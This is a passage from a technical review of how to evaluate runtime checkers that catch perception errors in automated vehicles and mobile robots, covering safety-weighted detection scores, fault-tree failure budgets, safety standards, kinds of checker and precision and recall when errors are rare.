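In one scene, the researchers raised the speeds of the nine objects to create a collision course. The detector found five of the objects and reported none that weren't there, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. But it missed a cyclist on a collision course, so its safety score was zero. The safety score can also rank detectors differently than mAP does. On real recordings, the detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

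The delay factor is harder to defend. It stays at 1 for delays of up to 0.1 seconds after an object enters the critical area, then falls in a straight line to 0 when the delay equals the braking time. At 50 km/h and 7 m/s², the braking time is 2 seconds, so a half-second delay gives a factor of 0.79. In the pedestrian example, that delay meant hitting her at 32 km/h. The collision factor penalises the frames in which she is missing, but in a long recording those few frames may have little effect on it.

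Some of the same researchers later revised the approach in *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). They argue that delay and collision relevance overlap too much for a score to count both, and that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distances work poorly in critical situations. Their score multiplies an object's criticality by the severity of the likely collision and gives the worst case 16 times the normal weight. In a simulated scene where the detector missed a car approaching from the left, the new object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

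The new rule for pedestrians also has a gap. It rates them as fully critical within a radius of four seconds' walk, about 5 to 6 metres. Taken literally, it doesn't give that rating to the pedestrian 22 metres ahead, whom the car has to detect almost at once. The verbal grades are inconsistent because both papers describe a score of 0.5 as a low probability of minor injuries, but the older one grades it "good" and the newer one "bad".

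### Which scores predict collisions

Neither paper compares its score with driving outcomes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) makes that comparison for several other scores. The researchers trained 16 lidar detectors, tested each with the same planner on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, and calculated how closely each score tracked the number of collisions.

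*Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tests a score that requires the reported box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and never to be farther away than the object. If the object's near side is 20 metres away, a box whose near side is at 24 metres fails and one at 16 metres passes, although a conventional position error is the same for both. A detector could satisfy the rule by placing every box right in front of the car, so the researchers combine the score with accuracy measures, averaging it with NDS to produce NDS-USC. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlation between NDS-USC and collision rates in the researchers' own earlier simulations.

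| Score | Correlation with collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | 0.955 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.653 | – |

Weighting by distance and penalising boxes that were too far away both helped. The two planner-based scores did worst, but both measured how many metres the planned path moved, and neither was PKL. Small differences between the scores mean little, because with 16 detectors the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, and half of the detectors were earlier training stages of the other half. A buyer also usually has to choose between two good detectors, which are harder to rank than a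 good one and a bad one.

Research on planners suggests that how far an error shifts the planned path is a weak measure of how dangerous the error is. A half-metre shift may be harmless on an empty road but fatal beside a cyclist. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant relation between a planner's average distance from the recorded human path and its closed-loop driving score. A score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which briefly simulates the planned path and checks for consequences such as collisions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight planners.

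Measures in physical units have an advantage for judging a checker because they score misses and ghosts separately. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* scores a miss by the hardest braking it would have required and a ghost by how much the car would have slowed for it. On nuScenes, the system CenterPoint produced more ghost cars than another system, AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's ghosts lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more needless braking in total. Between 65% and 93% of errors were below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. The paper recommends using the measures to find cases worth a closer look, but says they cannot replace closed-loop tests.

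### Passing a failure budget down to a learned component

After defining a hazardous error, the evaluator sets a permitted rate for it. Safety engineers do this with a fault tree, which has the harmful event at the top and the failures that could cause it below. An OR gate means any one failure is enough to cause the event, so for rare failures the probabilities add up. An AND gate means all the failures must occur together, so their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

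In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) gives the example of a neural network that detects No Entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, so that the system can warn the crew. Because the pilots are also looking out, a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to failures of the learned component. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, mainly because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight.

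The deadline comes from the aircraft's movement. At 30 knots, it covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and 20 metres while braking. If the camera can detect a sign from 85 metres, about 19 metres remain, or 1.2 seconds. The system collects 12 images in its detection window and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in each image and the images are independent, the failure probability is

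P(fail) = Σ_{i=7}^{12} C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^{12−i}

The probability reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, which gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The result is very sensitive to p. At p = 0.2, the probability would be 3.9 × 10⁻³, almost 20 times the limit.

Letting the network miss one sign in ten per image is acceptable only because errors in successive images are assumed to be independent. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and says that engineers must verify the component on real sequences. He also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, but the per-image requirement alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose low sun hides one sign in a hundred in all 12 images, and the network misses the other signs in 1% of images. Its average miss rate is about 2%, well within the requirement, yet it fails on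 at least one sign in a hundred, which is 50 times the limit. The evaluator therefore has to count the signs that the network fails on over a whole sequence, as well as its misses in individual images.

### Separate budgets for misses and false confirmations

Pai's fault tree includes false confirmations, in which the system reports a sign that isn't there. However, he derives numbers only for missed signs and gives them the entire budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. He notes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. The two failures need separate budgets because changing the confirmation rule reduces one and increases the other. The table again assumes that images are independent, and that the network misses a real sign in 10% of them, as in Pai's requirement, and reports a nonexistent one in 5%, a figure chosen for illustration.

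| Detections needed out of 12 | Chance of missing a real sign | Chance of a false confirmation per window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000000005 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.0000000004 |

The two probabilities also apply to different numbers of events. An aircraft passes two signs per flight, but an hour of taxiing contains about 3,000 windows of 1.2 seconds, nearly all of them without a sign. The six-detection rule would therefore produce about one false confirmation every 30 hours of taxiing. This is a nuisance if the system only warns the crew, although it may teach them to ignore the warnings, but a false confirmation that makes a car brake on a motorway is itself a hazard.

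A checker adds an AND gate, since a collision requires both a hazardous error by the perception model and a failure by the checker. Suppose the model makes one hazardous miss per 1,000 hours and the target is one resulting collision per 10 million hours. The checker may then let through only one hazardous miss in 10,000, so its coverage (the share of failures it prevents) must be 99.99%. In general, the required coverage is 1 − T/λ, where λ is the rate of hazardous misses and T is the permitted rate of collisions. If fog makes both the model and the checker fail in 1% of hazardous misses, there will be at least one collision per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the target, however well the checker performs otherwise. The error budget therefore needs a separate entry for common-cause failures.

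The budget depends on assumptions that may no longer be true after deployment. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start with the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to operate. They identify what evidence could undermine each claim during operation, then define what to monitor, how to judge it and what triggers a response. For the claim that an object detector meets its safety requirement, they propose counting missed detections across the fleet over a set period. The operator still needs a way to find those misses, because a vehicle keeps no record of an object that none of its systems detected.

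### What the standards require

The basic standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, last revised in 2018. Engineers using it rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D. Designers may split a demanding requirement between a main function and a checker, each developed to a lower level, but only if they can show that the two are sufficiently independent. At level D, the usual target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

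That number doesn't cover a neural network's mistakes. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a network that runs as built but misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers following it look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as glare or an unusual vehicle, and set and justify their own criteria for the risk that remains.

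Two newer documents add guidance for learned systems. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers safety requirements for AI components, their training data and their monitoring in operation. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and indicators that show whether the safety case's claims still hold in service. None of these documents sets a maximum rate of hazardous misses or a minimum coverage for a checker. They also leave it to the developer to show that a learned checker is independent enough of the learned perception model it monitors, even though the two may have been trained on similar data.

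Machinery standards are more numerical but narrower in scope. ISO 13849 grades the safety functions of a machine's control system from a to e, with grade d corresponding to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The calculation covers component faults and assumes that a working sensor detects what it should. IEC 61496 addresses that assumption for light curtains, laser scanners and similar devices by requiring them to detect test objects of specified size and surface. Such tests work for a light curtain because anything thick enough to block a beam will trigger it. They are less informative for a neural network, which may detect a test cylinder, or even a standing person, and still miss someone crouching behind a pallet.

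The standards address needless stops mainly when they create a safety risk. Under ISO 26262, unintended braking on a motorway is a hazardous event with its own rating, so the developer has to limit it. A robot that stops fifty times a shift without endangering anyone can still meet its safety requirements, so the buyer has to set a limit on such stops in the contract.

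## Choosing a checker: what each kind can and cannot detect

An error budget may require a checker to catch nearly every missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path. Some kinds of checker cannot do this, however well tuned, because nothing in their input shows that an object was missed. Others find missed objects but react to so many harmless things that the vehicle keeps stopping. An evaluator who knows what data each checker receives can rule out many unsuitable designs before running any tests.

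### Plausibility and consistency over time

The checkers that need the least computation apply rules to the perception model's own list of objects. Some rules concern a single frame, such as a limit on how large a pedestrian can be. Others compare successive frames. Like a tracker, the checker predicts where each object should be next, then looks for a detection near that point. A cyclist 20 metres away who is approaching at 5 m/s should be about 19.5 metres away a tenth of a second later. If the sensor still covers that spot but the new list has no object near it, the checker raises an alarm.

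Rules can also span several frames. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a rule that if the model reports a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it should still report one with a probability above 0.6 in the next five frames. Such rules need only a few calculations per object, but at 10 frames a second this one can take half a second to reveal a violation, which is too late if a pedestrian steps out close to the car.

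These checkers catch flickering detections, impossible jumps and objects that vanish. They can't catch an object that the model never detected, or a false detection that behaves like a real object. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of monitors that examine only detected objects. Because brief inconsistencies are common, the car should keep the lost object in memory and ease off the throttle rather than brake hard each time.

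### Uncertainty and unfamiliar input

An uncertainty estimate measures how much the perception model's output changes when the model is varied slightly. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random set of its units each time. An ensemble uses several separately trained networks instead. If the runs place a pedestrian at 18, 22 and 27 metres, her position is uncertain. If only three runs in ten detect her, the checker can treat her as a possible missed object. But if all ten runs miss her, their outputs all show an empty road and the checker gives no warning. Ten runs also need about ten times as much computation as one, and at 20 milliseconds each they take 0.2 seconds unless the hardware can run them in parallel.

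Other checkers test whether the input resembles the training data. A simple version records the range of values that the network's internal units produced during training and raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside that range. Another version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary street scenes reconstructs them well but does badly on unfamiliar scenes, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene.

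Unfamiliar input often leads to errors, but a model may correctly detect a car in a colour absent from its training data and miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary sunny street. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 frames are unfamiliar, and that the model makes a serious error in 20% of those and 2% of the rest, which gives 40 errors in unfamiliar frames and 196 in familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar input would catch 17% of the errors, and 160 of its 200 alarms would be false. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues argue that evaluators should score monitors on how well they detect wrong outputs.

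*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that surrounds learned perception with two monitors and a simpler fallback. It reports a test of the anomaly monitor, which detects unfamiliar inputs, on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. A person lay on the ground in front of the car. The training data contained no pedestrians in that position, so the monitor raised an alarm, and the car made an emergency stop and saved the recording. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. Because they repeated the scene used for retraining, the test doesn't show that the model would recognise someone lying elsewhere or in a different position.

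An alarm about unfamiliar input applies to the whole scene and may not show where any danger is. It can justify slowing down, switching to simpler perception or calling a remote operator, but the vehicle can't use it to decide which way to steer.

### Learned predictors of failure

A checker can also learn from the perception model's past mistakes. Engineers run the model on labelled recordings, record whether it succeeded or failed on each image, and train a second model to predict those results from information that will be available on the road.

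*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a predictor of object-detector misses whose reasoning people can read. It receives eight facts about each camera image, including the weather, road type, time of day, brightness, blur and contrast. The training algorithm groups similar conditions and picks a typical example p for each group. New conditions o belong to a group to the degree μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²), where σ² reflects how widely the group is spread. Each group has a rule, called fuzzy because membership can be partial, that predicts whether the detector will miss something. The algorithm found ten groups and linked two of them to misses, and one of these two covers dark city streets on clear nights. An operator can use such a rule to exclude those conditions from the operating domain.

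The predictor was much less useful as an alarm. Salvi and colleagues tested it on about 2,300 images from within the permitted conditions and counted a miss as hazardous if the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The fuzzy monitor raised needless alarms on 3.2% of the images but flagged none of the hazardous misses. A neural network replacing it flagged about 85% of them but raised needless alarms on 77% of the images. An alarm that went off at random that often would catch about 77% of the hazardous misses. There were about a dozen of these misses, so the difference is one image.

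Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety without reducing availability, and attribute the lack of a measured gain to how few hazards remained in the permitted conditions. The more basic problem is that the monitor's eight input facts describe the light, the weather and the street but contain no information about whether there is a car ahead. The exact figures are also doubtful. Every hazardous miss is either flagged or not, so safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57% of images.

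Predictors that receive the image itself, or the perception model's internal activity, have more information to use. They still need many labelled failures, and they may need retraining whenever the perception model changes. Failure detectors for robot arms work on the same principle but use sequences of movements instead of single images.

A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words, could also act as a checker. The software could send it the camera image and the object list, and prompt it to check whether the list leaves out anything in the vehicle's path. Its broad training might help it detect objects that the perception model has no class for, such as a mattress on the road. But it could also miss the same poorly lit pedestrian that the perception model missed, or describe something that isn't there. Speed is another limit, because if an answer takes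 one second, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres before it arrives. That delay makes the model better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether a stopped robotaxi may move off again, than to emergency braking.

### Comparing sensors and modules

A camera, a lidar and a radar respond to different physical properties, so one may detect what another misses. A checker can compare their object lists and raise an alarm when the lists differ, but a difference does not show which list is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone address this with a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail.

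Suppose a car has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion step that merges their lists. One test compares the lidar list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the merged list. If each test reliably fails when either of its lists is wrong, the smallest set of faults that explains the results is as follows:

| Lidar against camera | Camera against merged list | Smallest explanation |
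|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | no fault |
| fail | pass | lidar list is wrong |
| pass | fail | merged list is wrong |
| fail | fail | camera list is wrong |

When both tests fail, the lidar and merged lists might both be wrong, but this requires two faults where one is enough.

Real tests are less reliable, so the smallest explanation can identify the wrong sensor as faulty. Suppose the camera misses a deer that the lidar detects, and the fusion step uses the camera's result and omits the deer. The camera and merged lists agree, so only the first test fails, and the smallest explanation is that the lidar list is wrong. A probabilistic version of the graph can correct this by learning from labelled data how often each component and each test fails. If the camera misses objects five times as often as the lidar invents them, the camera is more likely to be wrong. If both detectors miss the deer,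 however, every test passes and neither version detects the error.

The study applied the method in simulation to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It compared the camera, lidar, radar and merged object lists in pairs, with three tests for each of the six pairs. The first test failed if the two lists contained different numbers of objects in the area both sensors could see, the second if matching objects were more than 2.5 metres apart, and the third if their classes differed. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed gave the right answer in 89% of the test cases, and the more elaborate methods did no better at this when they used tests from a single moment. They were more useful for identifying which component had failed, information the car needs before it can ignore a sensor.

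Most of the methods took less than 4 milliseconds to compute, but the tests ran only every 0.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. Evaluators should include both the computing time and the interval between tests in a checker's delay.

In one simulated drive, a deer crossed the road and only the radar detected it. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. The deer then left the radar's field of view while the camera and lidar were still missing it, so the sensors' object lists agreed again and the alarm stopped for a few metres. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the checker should take earlier detections into account, because a deer is unlikely to disappear. In ten runs of the same scene in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. The checker only diagnosed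 faults and did not brake, so these runs show only that there was time to stop.

The *Cage* also compares object lists, but only inside a safe zone that grows with the car's speed and bends with its steering, so distant mismatches don't trigger alarms. In the car park, the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera model detected a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the mismatch triggered an emergency stop.

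The full design uses several models and excludes any that disagree with the majority. This could be dangerous if two of three models miss a pedestrian, because the vote would exclude the only model that is right. The disagreement still raises an alarm, but the alarm protects the pedestrian only if the car slows down rather than relying on the majority's list. The test car had only two models, so it could not test the vote, and Aslam and colleagues report no measured rates of missed or false alarms.

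A single sensor is enough for a comparison. *FuzzRisk* uses a learned depth model to estimate the distance to every point in a camera image, picks out nearby objects where the distance changes sharply, and compares them with the detections of an ordinary camera-based detector. The depth method found 30% to 47% of the objects that the detector had missed, depending on the conditions. At night, it confirmed only 19% of the objects that the detector had found correctly, compared with 75% in normal conditions. Both methods use the same camera, so a dirty lens can make them fail at the same time.

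The software converts mismatches in position and distance into a risk score, and the car slows down when the score exceeds 0.5. Liao and colleagues report that it avoided more than 80% of collisions in simulated parking missions, but they do not give the number of runs. One weakness is that the software averages the mismatches over all the nearby objects it finds, so if the detector misses one pedestrian and locates nine parked cars perfectly, the average changes by only a tenth.

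### Error rules over several models

Engineers can also write down, or learn from data, when a model's predictions tend to be wrong. An error rule has the form "if the model predicts class A and condition c holds, treat the prediction as an error". Condition c might be that the model has also given the object a label that contradicts class A.

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, calculate what such rules can achieve. Let P be the model's precision for a class and q the share of its reports that meet the condition. If e is the share of those reports that are wrong, discarding them changes the precision by

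ΔP = q/(1 − q) × (e − (1 − P))

So the rule improves precision only if the reports it discards are wrong more often than the model's reports in general.

Suppose there are 1,200 pedestrians and the model makes 1,000 pedestrian reports, of which 900 are correct. A rule discards 100 reports, 40 of them wrong. Precision rises from 90% to 93.3%, but the rule has also discarded 60 correct reports, so recall falls from 75% to 70%. The 300 pedestrians that the model had already missed remain undetected. Discarding reports can never raise recall, and each correct report discarded becomes a new missed object. Such rules are therefore suited to removing ghosts and wrong classes, and a vehicle shouldn't use them to cancel braking unless another sensor confirms that the road is clear.

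Correction rules replace a label instead of deleting it. Shakarian and colleagues also prove that a correction rule lowers precision for the new class if the new label is right less often than the model's other reports of that class.

Combining several models can restore some of the lost recall, because one model may report what another missed. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) combined six object detectors, each trained on simulated aerial images in different weather. Error rules first remove suspect reports. The software then uses abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation, to decide for each model and class whether to accept the remaining reports. It keeps as many as it can while limiting contradictions, such as one model calling an object a pedestrian and another calling it a vehicle. Across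 15 test sets with mixed weather, the F1 score averaged 13.6% higher than the best single model's. On the hardest set it rose only from 0.18 to 0.21.

*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-written conditions with learned ones. Each detector represents an object internally as a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers summarised each class by three typical lists. They then trained a classifier to use a new object's distances to all of these lists to estimate the probability that the detector's label is wrong. The classifier found only 19% of the errors on average. On unaltered images, the whole method and a good form of majority voting both scored about 0.64. The method outperformed voting when the researchers altered objects to make three of the six models agree on a wrong class. With 90%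 of objects altered, it scored 0.42 and voting 0.35.

Neither experiment shows that the method works as a checker on a moving vehicle. Both studies used true labels, which a vehicle does not have. The 2025 study used them to decide which boxes from different models belonged to the same object, and the 2026 study used them to remove all ghosts before testing. The software processed whole test sets at once, which took up to 20 seconds with a fast approximate method and about five minutes with the exact one. A vehicle would also have to run six detectors, and the method, which only chooses among their reports, could not recover an object that all six missed.

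### An independent obstacle channel

The most direct way to find missed objects is to measure the space ahead without the perception model. The lidar routine in *Perception Simplex* does this by treating any steep surface as an obstacle. The *Cage* has a similar fallback path, which groups neighbouring lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The car is meant to switch to this path when the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, but this switch is still untested.

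Mobile robots in factories commonly use a safety-rated laser scanner. It sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane, usually close to the floor, and measures the distance to the nearest surface at each angle. The engineers who install it define a protective field around the robot. If anything enters the field, the scanner triggers a stop through a safety circuit that doesn't depend on the robot's main computer.

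The field must be at least as long as the stopping distance. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s with a total reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s² covers 0.45 metres before it starts braking and 1.13 metres while braking, so it needs about 1.6 metres, plus a margin for measurement error. At 0.5 m/s, it needs less than 0.3 metres before the margin is added. Many robots therefore switch to a smaller field when they slow down, which lets them pass through doorways and approach shelves.

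The scanner doesn't need to recognise what it detects, so it can make the robot stop for a crouching person whom a neural network misses. It can't detect a tabletop above its plane or a low object below it, and it treats a person and a cardboard box alike. Stopping for both is usually acceptable for a factory robot. Ferreira and colleagues explain why the same rule is too cautious for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A distance measurement alone doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle.

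An independent channel also gives the obstacle's position, so it can trigger braking directly. The extra sensor costs money, but the processing is simple and the delay is short.

### Glare, fog and dirty lenses

A checker can sometimes tell that a sensor isn't working well without knowing what the sensor has missed. It can measure the contrast and sharpness of a camera image, count overexposed pixels, or check whether a lidar is returning fewer points than usual. Tesla's driver-assistance software includes a visibility detector of this kind. These measurements take little computation, although the checker may average them over a second or more so that a passing shadow doesn't trigger an alarm.

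The natural fallback is to slow down. Suppose the system estimates that it can detect obstacles up to 40 metres away in fog. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car can stop within that distance from 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. If the actual detection range is only 20 metres, the safe speed drops to 39 km/h, so a fog detector that overestimates visibility can leave the car driving much too fast.

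A sudden loss of vision, such as when a car reaches the top of a hill and faces low sun, leaves less time to respond. The car may have to rely on another sensor while it slows, because a blinded camera can't guide it to the roadside. Ferreira and colleagues also distinguish poor images from clear images of unusual things. An overturned truck on a sunny day can produce a sharp image, so a detector of degraded sensing won't raise an alarm even if the perception model misses the truck.

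### Staying silent about harmless errors

A checker that also reports harmless errors causes many needless stops. The simplest remedy is a geometric limit such as the *Cage*'s safe zone, which excludes objects the car is not about to reach. But a fixed zone can leave out a fast car approaching from the side and include a parked car that the planned path avoids.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the risk of the planned path in two versions of the scene. One is the scene as the perception system reports it. The other is a plausible alternative that corrects a suspected error, for instance by adding a car that only the radar detected. For both versions, the software predicts many possible movements of the surrounding traffic and calculates the danger of each. It then estimates

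R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where A is the danger in the reported scene, B is the danger in the alternative and θ is a threshold. R is the probability that the alternative is dangerous when the reported scene appears safe. The software sets θ so that most of the predicted movements in the reported scene fall below it, and raises an alarm when R is high.

Suppose 95% of the predicted movements in the reported scene fall below the threshold. If the missing car is parked in a side street, adding it changes almost nothing, so R stays at a few per cent and the checker raises no alarm. If the car is stationary in the planned path, R may rise to 80% or more and trigger an alarm. In 100 simulated failures based on recorded traffic, the method scored twice the F1 of the best alternative.

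This method only filters alarms, so another checker has to detect the error first. At least one component must also have perceived the scene correctly, or the software can't construct the right alternative. The result also depends on the predicted traffic. If the software predicts that a missed cyclist will stop at the junction, the checker may dismiss an error that leads to a collision. The system has to repeat the calculation whenever the plan changes, because a missed car in the next lane becomes dangerous once the plan includes moving into that lane.

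### Which alarm can trigger which fallback

A fallback needs information that the alarm may not provide. Emergency braking requires good evidence of an obstacle in the path, and switching off a faulty sensor requires knowing which one has failed. A warning to a human driver requires less detail but more time. The table compares the errors each checker can catch and the responses it can support.

| Checker | Catches best | Cannot catch | Computing and delay | Suitable fallback |
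|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | flicker, jumps, vanishing objects | objects never reported, steady ghosts | very little computing, one or more frames | remember the object, ease off |
| Uncertainty estimate | unstable positions and classes | errors on which all runs agree | several runs per image | keep a larger distance, slow down |
| Test for unfamiliar input | new kinds of object or scene | errors in ordinary scenes | from simple range checks to an extra network | slow down, use simpler perception, call an operator |
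| Learned failure predictor | conditions in which errors are common | single misses, if it receives only general conditions | often little computing, but needs labelled failures | restrict the operating domain, warn the driver |
| Comparison of sensors | objects that one sensor misses or invents | errors that all sensors share | milliseconds, plus the interval between tests | slow down, stop, ignore a faulty sensor |
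| Error rules over several models | wrong or contradictory classes | objects that every model misses | several detectors, so far run in batches | correct a label, save the case for review |
| Independent obstacle channel | missed objects of any class | objects outside its view or too low | simple processing, short delay | brake or make a protective stop |
| Detector of degraded sensing | fog, glare, dirt | errors in clear images | little computing, up to seconds | lower the speed, clean the sensor, pull over |

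Some of these checkers work well together. In fog, a lidar routine may detect a low obstacle only at short range, and a checker that detects degraded sensing can keep the car slow enough to stop within that range.

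## Scoring a checker on recorded data

Once the evaluator has ruled out checkers that can't detect the errors that matter, the easiest way to test the rest is to run them on labelled recordings. The labels show in which frames the perception model made a hazardous error. The evaluator counts how many of those frames the checker flags, and how many harmless frames it flags. This is much quicker than test driving, but a checker can do well on several of the usual scores and still be unusable in a vehicle.

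### Four outcomes

Every frame has one of four outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous error | caught error (true positive, TP) | missed error (false negative, FN) |
| No hazardous error | false alarm (false positive, FP) | correct silence (true negative, TN) |

These terms describe the checker. If the perception model misses a pedestrian and the checker raises an alarm, the frame is a false negative for the model but a true positive for the checker. Some papers reverse the convention. In *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), which tests a checker for unfamiliar objects, a "false negative" is a familiar object the checker wrongly flagged, which is a false alarm in the table above.

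Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of hazardous errors that the checker catches. It doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that raises an alarm in every frame has a recall of 100%. The false alarm rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the share of harmless frames with an alarm. There are so many harmless frames that even a tiny rate can mean enough false alarms to keep stopping the vehicle. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of alarms that are correct. It doesn't count missed errors, and it depends on how common errors are in the test set. Accuracy, the share of all frames that the checker judges correctly, is the least useful of these measures, because a checker that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate if one frame in 100,000 is hazardous.

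A checker that raises alarms at random has a recall about equal to its false alarm rate, so a useful checker needs a recall well above that rate. Not all checkers achieve this. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) tested three checkers on 79 sets of images and found them no more accurate than a random one. One of the simpler classifiers that Salvi and colleagues tried flagged about 39% of the images in which the detector had missed an object, with a false alarm rate of about 40%.

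Most checkers compute a score for each frame and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect checker scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

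AUROC gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but a vehicle can only tolerate rates close to zero. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a checker to predict, from a lidar detector's internal activity over four frames, whether the detector had missed an object in the 50 metres ahead. The checker's AUROC was 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised false alarms on 76% of the frames without a miss. About 18% of its alarms would then be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms on the same frames. *TRIM* therefore recommends the checker only as a supplement to other evidence.

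### When errors are rare

Suppose hazardous errors occur in 1 of 100,000 frames, and the perception model processes 10 frames a second. A checker catches 90% of these errors and raises false alarms on 0.1% of frames. An hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, of which 0.36 on average contain a hazardous error. The checker catches 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32 of these errors an hour, or about one every three hours. It also raises 0.001 × 36,000 = 36 false alarms an hour, so only about 1 alarm in 112 is correct.

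*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the share of hazardous frames, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The false alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009% for half of the alarms to be correct. A developer can get a much higher share of correct alarms without improving the checker, by testing it on recordings with more errors.

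| Share of hazardous frames in the test set | Precision of the same checker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.9% |

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a checker that predicts whether an end-to-end model's planned path will lead to a collision. On recorded drives, where 8% of the samples were dangerous, the checker's precision was 63% at the threshold that caught half of the dangerous samples. In simulated emergencies, where half of the samples were dangerous, its precision at the same recall was 95%. Its AUROC was slightly lower in the emergencies (0.87) than on the recorded drives (0.90).

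AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of frames that contain errors, so it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that when harmless cases are very common, many additional false alarms barely change the false alarm rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) therefore recommends adding a precision-recall curve. The curve helps only if errors are about as common in the test set as on the road.

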